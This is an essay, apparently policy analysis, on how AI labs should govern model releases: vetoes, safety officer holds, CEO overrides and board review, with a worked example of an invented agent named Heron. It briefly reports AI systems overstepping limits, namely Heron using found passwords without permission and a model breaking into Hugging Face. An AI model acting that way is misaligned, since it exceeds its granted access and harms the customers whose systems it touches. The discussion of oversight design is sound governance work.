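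A lab can shorten needless stops by limiting reviewers to a short hold. If a hold does a tenth as much harm as a full stop, the vetoes become better once a missed danger does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a full stop. This assumes that the lab finds the right answer during the hold. If the hold expires and the lab launches without an answer, the hold has only postponed the danger.

The difference between 24 and 2.4 could easily change which rule is better. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the harm would come to $200 billion and a full needless stop would cost $1 billion. If every missed danger led to that harm, each would cost as much as 200 needless stops, and three vetoes would be clearly better than a majority vote. If only one in ten did, a missed danger would cost as much as 20 stops on average, and a majority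 vote would be slightly better. With short holds, the vetoes would be better in both cases.

The right rule also depends on how likely the proposed releases are to be dangerous. Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should require more approvals when it faces worse projects. If 20% of the releases were dangerous instead of 5%, the break-even figure for full stops would fall from 24 to about 5. A lab could reasonably require unanimity for a model close to a danger threshold and a simple majority for a small update to an old one.

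Adding vetoes soon causes many needless stops for each missed danger it prevents. Going from three vetoes to five would prevent about 1.2 more missed dangers per 1,000 proposals but cause about 132 more needless stops, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed danger did more harm than about 107 needless stops. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of required approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. In the example, requiring four approvals out of five misses nearly as few dangers as three vetoes do and causes less than a third as many needless stops.

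### Reviewers with the same evidence

These results depend heavily on reviewers making mistakes independently, which is unlikely at a lab. The safety team, the board and an outside evaluator may all read the same test report. If the test failed to bring out a dangerous ability, all three will probably approve the model.

Suppose three reviewers each have a veto. Half the time they rely on the same report and reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and the rest of the time they judge independently. They would miss 16.4% of dangers, compared with 2.7% if they always judged independently. If they always agreed, they would catch no more dangers than one reviewer.

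OpenAI had underestimated the capabilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face, and a second approver relying on the same estimate would not have corrected the error. A second veto helps much more if its holder has run different tests or talked to different staff.

The model also leaves out the reasons for a reviewer's objection. Sah and Stiglitz assume each member reports only yes or no, because sharing everything would take too long. In that case, one objection against two approvals is weak evidence, since it may well be a mistake, but the objector may know something the others don't.

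Suppose only one of the three reviewers understands computer security. That reviewer passes a dangerous model 30% of the time. The other two can't see the danger, so they pass the model 90% of the time, just as they would a safe one. Under a majority vote, the lab would miss 86.4% of such dangers, because the other two would usually outvote the specialist. If each reviewer had a veto, the lab would miss 24.3%, and almost all of that improvement would come from the specialist's veto. If only the specialist had a veto, the lab would miss 30% and needlessly stop only 10% of safe releases.

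This is a good argument for giving vetoes to people who know different things, each on their own subject. A majority vote suits people judging the same evidence, because it cancels out some of their individual mistakes. It would have made poor use of Roger Boisjoly's knowledge of how cold affected the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger's boosters.

### Reviewers who rely on one another

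People may also judge differently when they know that others have a veto. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When a conviction needs a unanimous vote, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that eleven others would not all do that without good evidence, and so vote to convict too.

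Reviewers at a lab are in much the same position if a release needs everyone's approval. In the earlier example, a reviewer who has doubts but doesn't know the others' views should put the chance of danger at 27%. If the other two have approved the model, the chance falls to 4%. A reviewer who thinks a missed danger is ten times as bad as a needless stop should object at 27% and approve at 4%.

If all three reason like this, though, their approvals become less informative, because some come from people who had doubts. In the example, a reviewer with doubts ends up approving the release about 26% of the time. Missed dangers rise from 2.7% to 11.2%, which is still lower than under the majority rule, while needless stops fall only from 27.1% to 20.6%. But Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that in larger groups, requiring unanimity can produce more of both errors than a majority vote does.

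Sah and Stiglitz had reached a more reassuring result. They showed that members who are likely to approve a good project and reject a bad one should follow their own evidence, whatever the others do. The reviewers in the example meet that condition. But Sah and Stiglitz compared following the evidence only with doing the opposite. The trouble arises because Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors can also ignore their evidence.

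Jurors talk before they vote, which may solve much of the problem. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, by Peter Coughlan, adds discussion and mistrials to the model and argues that unanimity then works well. If all the jurors want the same outcome, they can share their doubts openly instead of guessing what the others know. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that the unanimity rule did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

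These mathematical results describe idealised jurors, and a safety reviewer may be more stubborn or more afraid of being blamed if something goes wrong. But people do sometimes rely on others in this way, as Credit Suisse's risk staff did when they accepted the business side's assurance about Archegos.

### How long the delays of 2026 lasted

The three delays of 2026 whose approximate lengths are public were all fairly short, although the usual objection to vetoes is that they will paralyse a company. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra, and released the model 27 days later. The waits for GPT-6.1 Astra's successor and for Anthropic's safer version of Claude Mythos Preview lasted about two months at most. By comparison, medical ethics boards at the median clinic took more than nine months to approve a single study.

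We can learn little from these cases about a real dispute, because the leaders of both companies seem to have agreed with the delays. If a safety team used a veto and the chief executive thought it was wrong, the argument could last much longer. Anthropic's pause on general releases, reported on 30 November, was only days old in early December and could outlast all the others.

Safety measures can delay more than a launch. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at a security conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards that allowed Astra's release would sometimes slow or halt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, and that it expected this to happen more at launch than it ultimately wanted.

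Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 before OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra ready. OpenAI has not published figures on how many of its users switched or how many came back.

The length of a delay also depends on whether reviewers work at the same time or in sequence. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the least time is lost when all members of a committee review a project at once, and the most when it goes through a chain of approvals. If three reviewers need a week each, they can review a safe release in one week by working at the same time, but it takes three weeks if they work one after another.

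### Workers on company boards

Better evidence on paralysis comes from Europe, where many countries' laws give workers seats on company boards, a practice economists call codetermination. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that it would ruin companies, because workers would take the returns and investors would stop putting money in. A company whose directors could not agree would also probably invest less, or later.

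A German reform accidentally created a good test of worker representation on boards. Stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. The reform abolished that rule for most companies incorporated after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies incorporated shortly before and shortly after that date. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

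They found no effect on wages, and the companies with worker directors did not invest less. If anything, these companies had more capital. A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the working paper, puts their long-term capital stocks 40% to 50% higher, but *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), by two of the same researchers, reports only "slightly higher capital intensity". Worker directors may not increase a lab's investment, but the prediction that they would ruin companies was wrong.

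In 1991, Finland gave workers a weaker right in companies with at least 150 employees. Companies and workers could negotiate their own arrangement, and most chose an advisory council. If they could not agree, workers got 20% of the seats on a board or management group. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies above and below the threshold before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7% in covered companies, although the margin of error runs from under 1% to about 13%. Companies did not keep their staff just below 150 to avoid the law, which suggests that managers did not find it very burdensome.

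Workers and managers in both countries tend to cooperate, so the results might not hold where relations are hostile. France is a useful check because its employers and unions often fight. In 2015 it extended worker board representation to companies with at least 1,000 employees. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) found no harm to productivity or profits near that threshold. Its estimates for investment were positive but mostly too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Stricter rules on redundancies apply at the same threshold, but they date from 2002, so comparing companies before and after 2015 largely separates the two effects.

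This evidence is limited mainly because shareholders' directors can almost always outvote worker directors. Even in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, where workers hold half the seats, the shareholders' side has the casting vote. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) notes that no country has tried proposals to require workers' consent to company decisions. The closest case is Germany's coal, steel and mining industry, where workers in larger companies have half the seats and shareholders have no casting vote.

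The studies test what happens when workers get a voice, with reassuring results, but they provide little evidence on vetoes. They measured investment and output, not how long a board took to decide. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* concludes that worker directors carry useful information in both directions without substantially changing high-level decisions.

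German workers do have vetoes over some narrower matters. A works council, which employees elect at their own workplace, can block a dismissal it considers unwarranted, and the company must then go to a labour court to override it. Jäger and colleagues found that workplace councils generally have small economic effects too. But the natural experiment they relied on most for that conclusion comes from Finland, where workplace representatives have no such vetoes.

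### What a delay can cost

A needless delay can lead to deaths as well as lost sales. Suppose a new model would help doctors prevent 1,000 more deaths a year than the models they already use. A four-week delay would then lead to about 77 more deaths. The extra delays from using three full vetoes instead of a majority vote would be justified only if the average missed danger would kill at least 1,900 people or so. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of deaths, so the choice would be close even on these assumptions.

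However, the assumptions favour a fast release, because they require hospitals to start using the model on the day it comes out, and few organisations adopt new software that quickly. OpenAI's account of the Astra delay includes no estimate of lives lost or other harm to the public, though the delay may still have caused some.

The argument about market position is strongest when the first to finish takes everything. Sah and Stiglitz give the example of a patent race, in which a short delay can destroy a project's value. Selling AI models is less like that, because customers who can leave within a day can return just as quickly. A lab could still lose a long contract or the money it needs for its next model, but it already has much more reason to consider those losses than the harm a dangerous model would do to strangers.

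Anthropic argues that a careful lab makes the world less safe by stopping alone. This applies more to long pauses than to short holds, because a month's delay gives less careful rivals the lead only if they were already about a month behind. The argument would be stronger for short holds if many of them added up, or if one lab's reviewers used them far more often than reviewers elsewhere.

Delay can also leave defenders without a tool they need. A model that finds security flaws can help people repair them, and attackers may soon have something similar. But a lab can provide some of this help before general release, as Anthropic did by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. When OpenAI found during testing that Astra had used two previously unknown flaws in one of its attacks, OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Defenders without early access still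 have to wait, and those with the least money and staff may be the least likely to get it.

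## In what order, and with what powers, should these voices be heard?

A lab should hear first from the people who know most about a product and its dangers, then from those with the power to release or stop it. Its ethics council could advise while the product is still being designed, and the product and safety teams could advise next. The chief executive would then decide whether to release it, but a safety officer could delay the release for a limited time. A board committee would review any decision to override the officer.

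No lab is known to use this whole process. The table shows which parts labs already practise and which parts researchers have proposed. Rules marked "Inferred" are based only on what has gone wrong at labs, banks and NASA, and nobody is known to have tested them at an AI lab.

| Step | Who acts | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the purpose at the design stage | Ethics council | Sets conditions | Practised at Microsoft |
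| Sort the release by stakes | Safety officer | Chooses the level of review | Labs practise sorting; the officer's role is inferred |
| Write separate cases | Product team and safety team | Advice | Partly practised; the ban on editing is inferred |
| Write private judgements, then meet | Reviewers | Advice | Tested outside AI; inferred for labs |
| Stop the release for up to ten working days | Safety officer | Hold | Inferred |
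| Decide, and answer any objection in writing | Chief executive | Override | NASA has recorded and answered dissent; the rest is inferred |
| Review every override before launch | Board committee | Veto | OpenAI's committee can halt a release; automatic review is inferred |
| Report findings at any time | Outside evaluators | Advice, sent straight to the committee | Agreed for one pilot at OpenAI |
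| Answer a large petition | Management | None for the signers beyond advice | Inferred |
| Compare predictions with results | Internal auditors | Report to the committee | Auditors proposed by researchers; this task is inferred |

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models.

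A company that signs this part must decide who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who checks that the whole system is adequate. A large company can meet the requirement by having a board committee oversee the risks and the executives who run research or products manage them. An executive who runs neither monitors their work, and someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements work. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

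OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety in 2026, which is in tension with that separation. It could still comply if another executive did the monitoring. It could also defend a different arrangement, because the separation is a safe way to comply with the Code but not the only one.

California's SB 53 is much less specific. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how they review risks and protections before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how they make sure staff follow the process. The law doesn't require any particular officer or committee, so a framework that let the chief executive decide alone would probably be legal.

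SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If a lab's framework gave a safety officer the power to hold a deployment, a chief executive who ignored the hold could expose the company to a civil penalty. This makes the published framework a better place for the rule than an internal memo.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a lab might address both sets of requirements in one document. METR says it does not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

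### Three lines of defence, and a stronger alternative

The Code divides the work much as the three lines of defence model does. At a lab, the research and product teams would form the first line, the safety officer's staff the second, and the internal auditors the third. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% said their organisations used the model. Its popularity is only weak evidence that it works, since Credit Suisse had risk staff in both of the first two lines and still mishandled Archegos.

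Internal auditors may be the most useful part for a lab to copy. They would tell the board how far to trust the safety officer's report on how dangerous a model is. Schuett (2024) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that they would answer to the board, not senior management, and could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. OpenAI has given its outside evaluators much less access.

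Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had such auditors when he wrote. He also warned that the auditors would slow the work, that managers might win them over, and that few people understand both auditing and AI.

For models that only staff will use, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger process, in which an internal team would test each model and write a report, and a separate board would decide whether staff could use it and for what. The board could consist of independent experts or, once models became a concern for national security, government officials.

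That plan would protect better against a determined chief executive, who would no longer make the decision. But the board would have to understand every such model well enough to approve it, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a company might be able to disband a board it had appointed. Reviewing only overrides takes less of outsiders' time. The same process should still cover internal use, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

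### Sorting releases and making the case

A lab that reviewed every small update at length would soon stop taking the reviews seriously. It could instead sort releases into three levels. A routine release adds no new abilities, tools or kinds of user, and needs only automated tests and one safety reviewer's approval. A major release is a new flagship model, or an old one with significant new abilities. A critical release involves a model near a danger threshold, or a step the lab can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

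Labs already use danger thresholds in this way. METR's example framework adds triggers for retesting a model, such as giving it to new teams or letting it use new tools.

The safety officer should choose the level of review, to prevent a repeat of the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed one. Any reviewer could move a release up a level, but only the officer could move it down. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users might have looked routine, but under this rule its testers could have asked for a fuller review.

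The product team then writes a case for the release, explaining who will benefit and what would be lost by delaying it. The safety team separately describes what its tests found, what they could not rule out and how much risk remains. The product team has to show that the model is safe enough, so the safety team never has to prove that it is dangerous, as Challenger's engineers were asked to do for the shuttle launch.

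Both documents should reach the chief executive unedited, unlike the review of Bard. OpenAI already records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Those conditions would be useful in any safety case, because the lab would know what to watch for after launch.

### Private judgements before the meeting

Before they meet, each reviewer would write down how likely they think the main dangers are, why, and what they know that the others may not. Otherwise the most senior person may speak first and the rest may adjust their views to match.

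The idea comes from the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and then answer again. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed tests of it in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. They showed no consistent advantage over other structured methods, so a lab need not copy Delphi exactly. The repeated rounds also take time and some experts drop out, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field.

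The reviewers should still meet. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017) found that averaging the agreed answers of four small groups was more accurate than averaging 5,180 people's separate estimates. But *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) found that discussion can raise or lower accuracy, depending on what people thought beforehand, because it gives some members much more influence than others. Exchanging only numerical estimates had a more consistent effect than discussion.

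The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines discussion with individual estimates. Experts give their lowest and highest plausible figures and a best estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, so nobody has to accept a consensus. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used the protocol to judge whether social science findings would hold up when others repeated the work. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) applied it to natural resource management, partly to show that it could work when time and money were short.

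A lab should be wary of averaging the estimates, though. If only one of eight reviewers knows about a weakness, the average will mostly reflect the other seven. The estimates would be more useful for deciding who speaks first, which should be the person who disagrees most with the others.

The meeting could include a premortem, an exercise the psychologist Gary Klein developed. The leader announces that the project has failed badly, everyone privately writes down possible reasons, and the group goes through them one at a time. In *The premortem*, Collins calls the research on it thin. A 1989 study found that people thought of about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, but did not assess whether the reasons were good. Klein later described the result as people being better able to identify reasons correctly, which the study had not shown.

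A 2016 experiment is more encouraging. Teams drawn from 101 programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The teams that held a premortem found more risks that experts judged both creative and plausible than the teams that brainstormed. They were also better at spotting the surprises from the real project behind the exercise. The evidence is limited, but a premortem is worth trying because it takes only 45 minutes.

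### The hold and the override

After the meeting, the safety officer could hold a major or critical release for up to ten working days. The officer would have to name the unanswered question and the evidence that would settle it. Without that condition, the officer could use a hold to delay any release they dislike. A further hold would require new evidence.

Ten working days is a judgement, since no study shows how long a hold should last. It gives a team time to repeat an experiment or build a missing test, and it is short enough that the officer can reasonably use the power when they have a serious doubt. The board should appoint the officer and have the sole right to dismiss them. The small study of bank risk officers suggests that reporting to the board helps, and an officer the chief executive can fire may hesitate to stop the chief executive's launch.

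If the officer has not withdrawn the objection when the hold ends, the chief executive can go ahead only by writing an override that answers the objection, explains why the benefits justify the risk and says what the lab will do if the officer turns out to be right. NASA's administrator did roughly this before the shuttle flight of July 2006. The officer's dissent is attached to the override, and only the officer may edit the dissent.

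Both documents then go to a board committee, which has three working days to act. A major release goes ahead unless the committee stops it, and if the officer raises no objection, it needs no decision from the committee. A critical release needs the committee's approval, so a director who is travelling or hasn't read the papers can't let it through by saying nothing.

### Evaluators, petitions and predictions

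Outside evaluators should send their findings to the committee and management at the same time. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce provides for something similar, but OpenAI's May 2026 framework only has outside experts assist the Safety Advisory Group. Evaluators could not stop a release themselves, but they could ask the safety officer for a hold.

Management would have to answer any petition signed by 5% of staff or by 200 people, whichever is fewer. A percentage alone would set too high a bar at a large company. The 2026 letter against Google's classified contract, for example, would have fallen far short of 5%. Management would have to address the signers' main arguments within five working days, and before the launch or contract if the petition came earlier. It would also send the committee a copy of its answer. An employee with secret or dangerous information should go to the safety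 officer or the internal auditors instead.

After the release, the auditors would compare the reviewers' forecasts with what happened. Disasters are too rare to test the forecasts well, so reviewers should also forecast smaller events, such as whether users find a way around a safeguard within 30 days. Suppose the safety officer puts the chance of such a workaround at 30% for each of 20 releases, and the chief executive puts it at 5%. The officer expects about six releases to have one, and the chief executive expects about one. After the 20 releases, the committee would have a fair idea whose judgement to trust on that kind of question.

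### An invented release, day by day

Suppose a lab with 2,000 employees has built Heron, an agent that manages customers' cloud computing accounts. During the design stage, the ethics council required Heron to ask before deleting any data. The chief executive plans to launch it on working day 12.

**Day 1.** The safety officer classes Heron as a major release because it can act on other companies' systems.

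On day 3, the product and safety teams submit their two cases. The product team estimates that each week of delay would cost $10 million in sales. The safety team reports that in 2 of 400 trials, Heron came across a password and used it without permission.

On day 4, eight reviewers privately estimate the chance that, within 30 days of launch, Heron will misuse a customer's password and go unnoticed for more than an hour. Seven say 5%. A security engineer says 40%, because she knows that one cloud company's activity records reach the lab's monitoring system several hours late. Reporting only the average, 9.4%, would have hidden her warning.

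On day 5, the engineer speaks first at the meeting, and most of the others raise their estimates. The chief executive still wants to launch on day 12 and argues that customers can limit what Heron can access. The safety officer imposes a hold until day 15 to find out whether the monitoring catches at least 95% of misuse within an hour.

**Day 8.** In a petition, 120 employees ask the lab not to sell Heron to a foreign police force. That passes the lab's threshold of 100, so management has to reply by day 13. Management declines to rule out the sale but agrees that the ethics council will review it first, and the hold continues regardless.

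**Day 10.** An outside evaluator tells the safety officer, management and the board committee that Heron misuses passwords more often during long tasks.

On day 14, engineers finish staging 200 cases of misuse. The monitoring catches 176 of them (88%) in time. It catches 147 of 150 on two cloud companies' systems, but only 29 of 50 on the system with the late records.

On day 15, the hold ends, and the safety officer still objects. The chief executive writes an override because they think the engineers will fix the delay within weeks and the risk until then is tolerable. In the attached dissent, the officer suggests launching only where the monitoring works.

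**Day 17.** The committee questions the chief executive and the officer separately. It allows the launch on the two systems that passed and vetoes it on the third until the monitoring there reaches 95%. The reviewers make new forecasts, because their earlier ones were about a version of the launch that will not happen.

**Day 18.** Heron launches six working days late. The product team estimates that the delay has cost about $12 million, not counting whatever the lab loses while customers of the third cloud company wait.

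The engineer could have been wrong. If the monitoring had passed on all three systems, the officer would have withdrawn the objection on day 14 and Heron could have launched the next day, three working days late. The needless stop would have cost about $6 million.

### Would one person decide better?

Some executives would argue that a single accountable person decides faster and more carefully than a group, and there is a little evidence for this. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes a 1989 experiment in which groups of students forecast a shop's sales. Groups that chose one member to answer for them did well, apparently because they were good at picking the best forecaster.

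A lab's reviewers do not choose their chief executive, and nobody appoints a chief executive mainly for skill at judging whether a monitoring system works. The process also leaves the decision with one person, who must hear and answer the objection. The more serious worry is that a chief executive who expects the committee to catch mistakes will take less care. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the three lines of defence: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Naming one person for each step should help but won't remove the problem.

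### Would people write to protect themselves?

Reviewers who know that others may read their words after an accident have a reason to list every conceivable risk. A page limit would help, and so would the rule that a hold must name a specific question. Comparing forecasts with results would also expose a reviewer who predicts trouble every time.

California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and a lab's lawyers might reasonably fear that written dissent will end up as evidence in a similar case. Executives could then encourage staff to raise doubts only aloud. But companies that sign the EU Code must record their key decisions on serious risks and show those records to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Written records can also help directors defend themselves under Delaware law.

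### Could a small lab manage it?

The full process needs a safety officer, internal auditors and a working board committee, which a lab with 30 employees can't easily provide. The Code lets a small or medium-sized company have one director oversee the risks and one senior person monitor them without the strict separation from research and products. SB 53's duty to publish a framework applies only above $500 million in revenue. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models.

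A small lab could keep the least demanding parts of the process: two short written cases, private estimates before the meeting, and the power for someone who doesn't run the product to hold the release. It could pay an outside evaluator to do some of the auditors' work. A shortage of staff is a weak excuse for a lighter process on a critical release, because a dangerous model does as much harm whether a small or a large lab built it. A lab that can't find one independent person to check such a model could limit the release to a few vetted users.

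### Should governments decide instead?

No internal process settles whether a private company should be allowed to impose such risks on the public. Schuett argues that AI developers should not "grade their own homework" and will eventually need regulation. Stix and colleagues would let government officials decide on the internal use of some models.

Neither the Code nor SB 53 gives officials that power before a release. The AI Office normally receives a company's report on a model by the time the model goes on sale, though the Commission can later ask for a recall. Governments also have their own interests. The Pentagon, for example, is one of the labs' customers.

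Even a regulator with the power to approve every model would rely heavily on what the lab's own staff had found. If the law let the regulator see overrides and the dissents attached to them, it could first examine the releases that the lab's safety officer had opposed.
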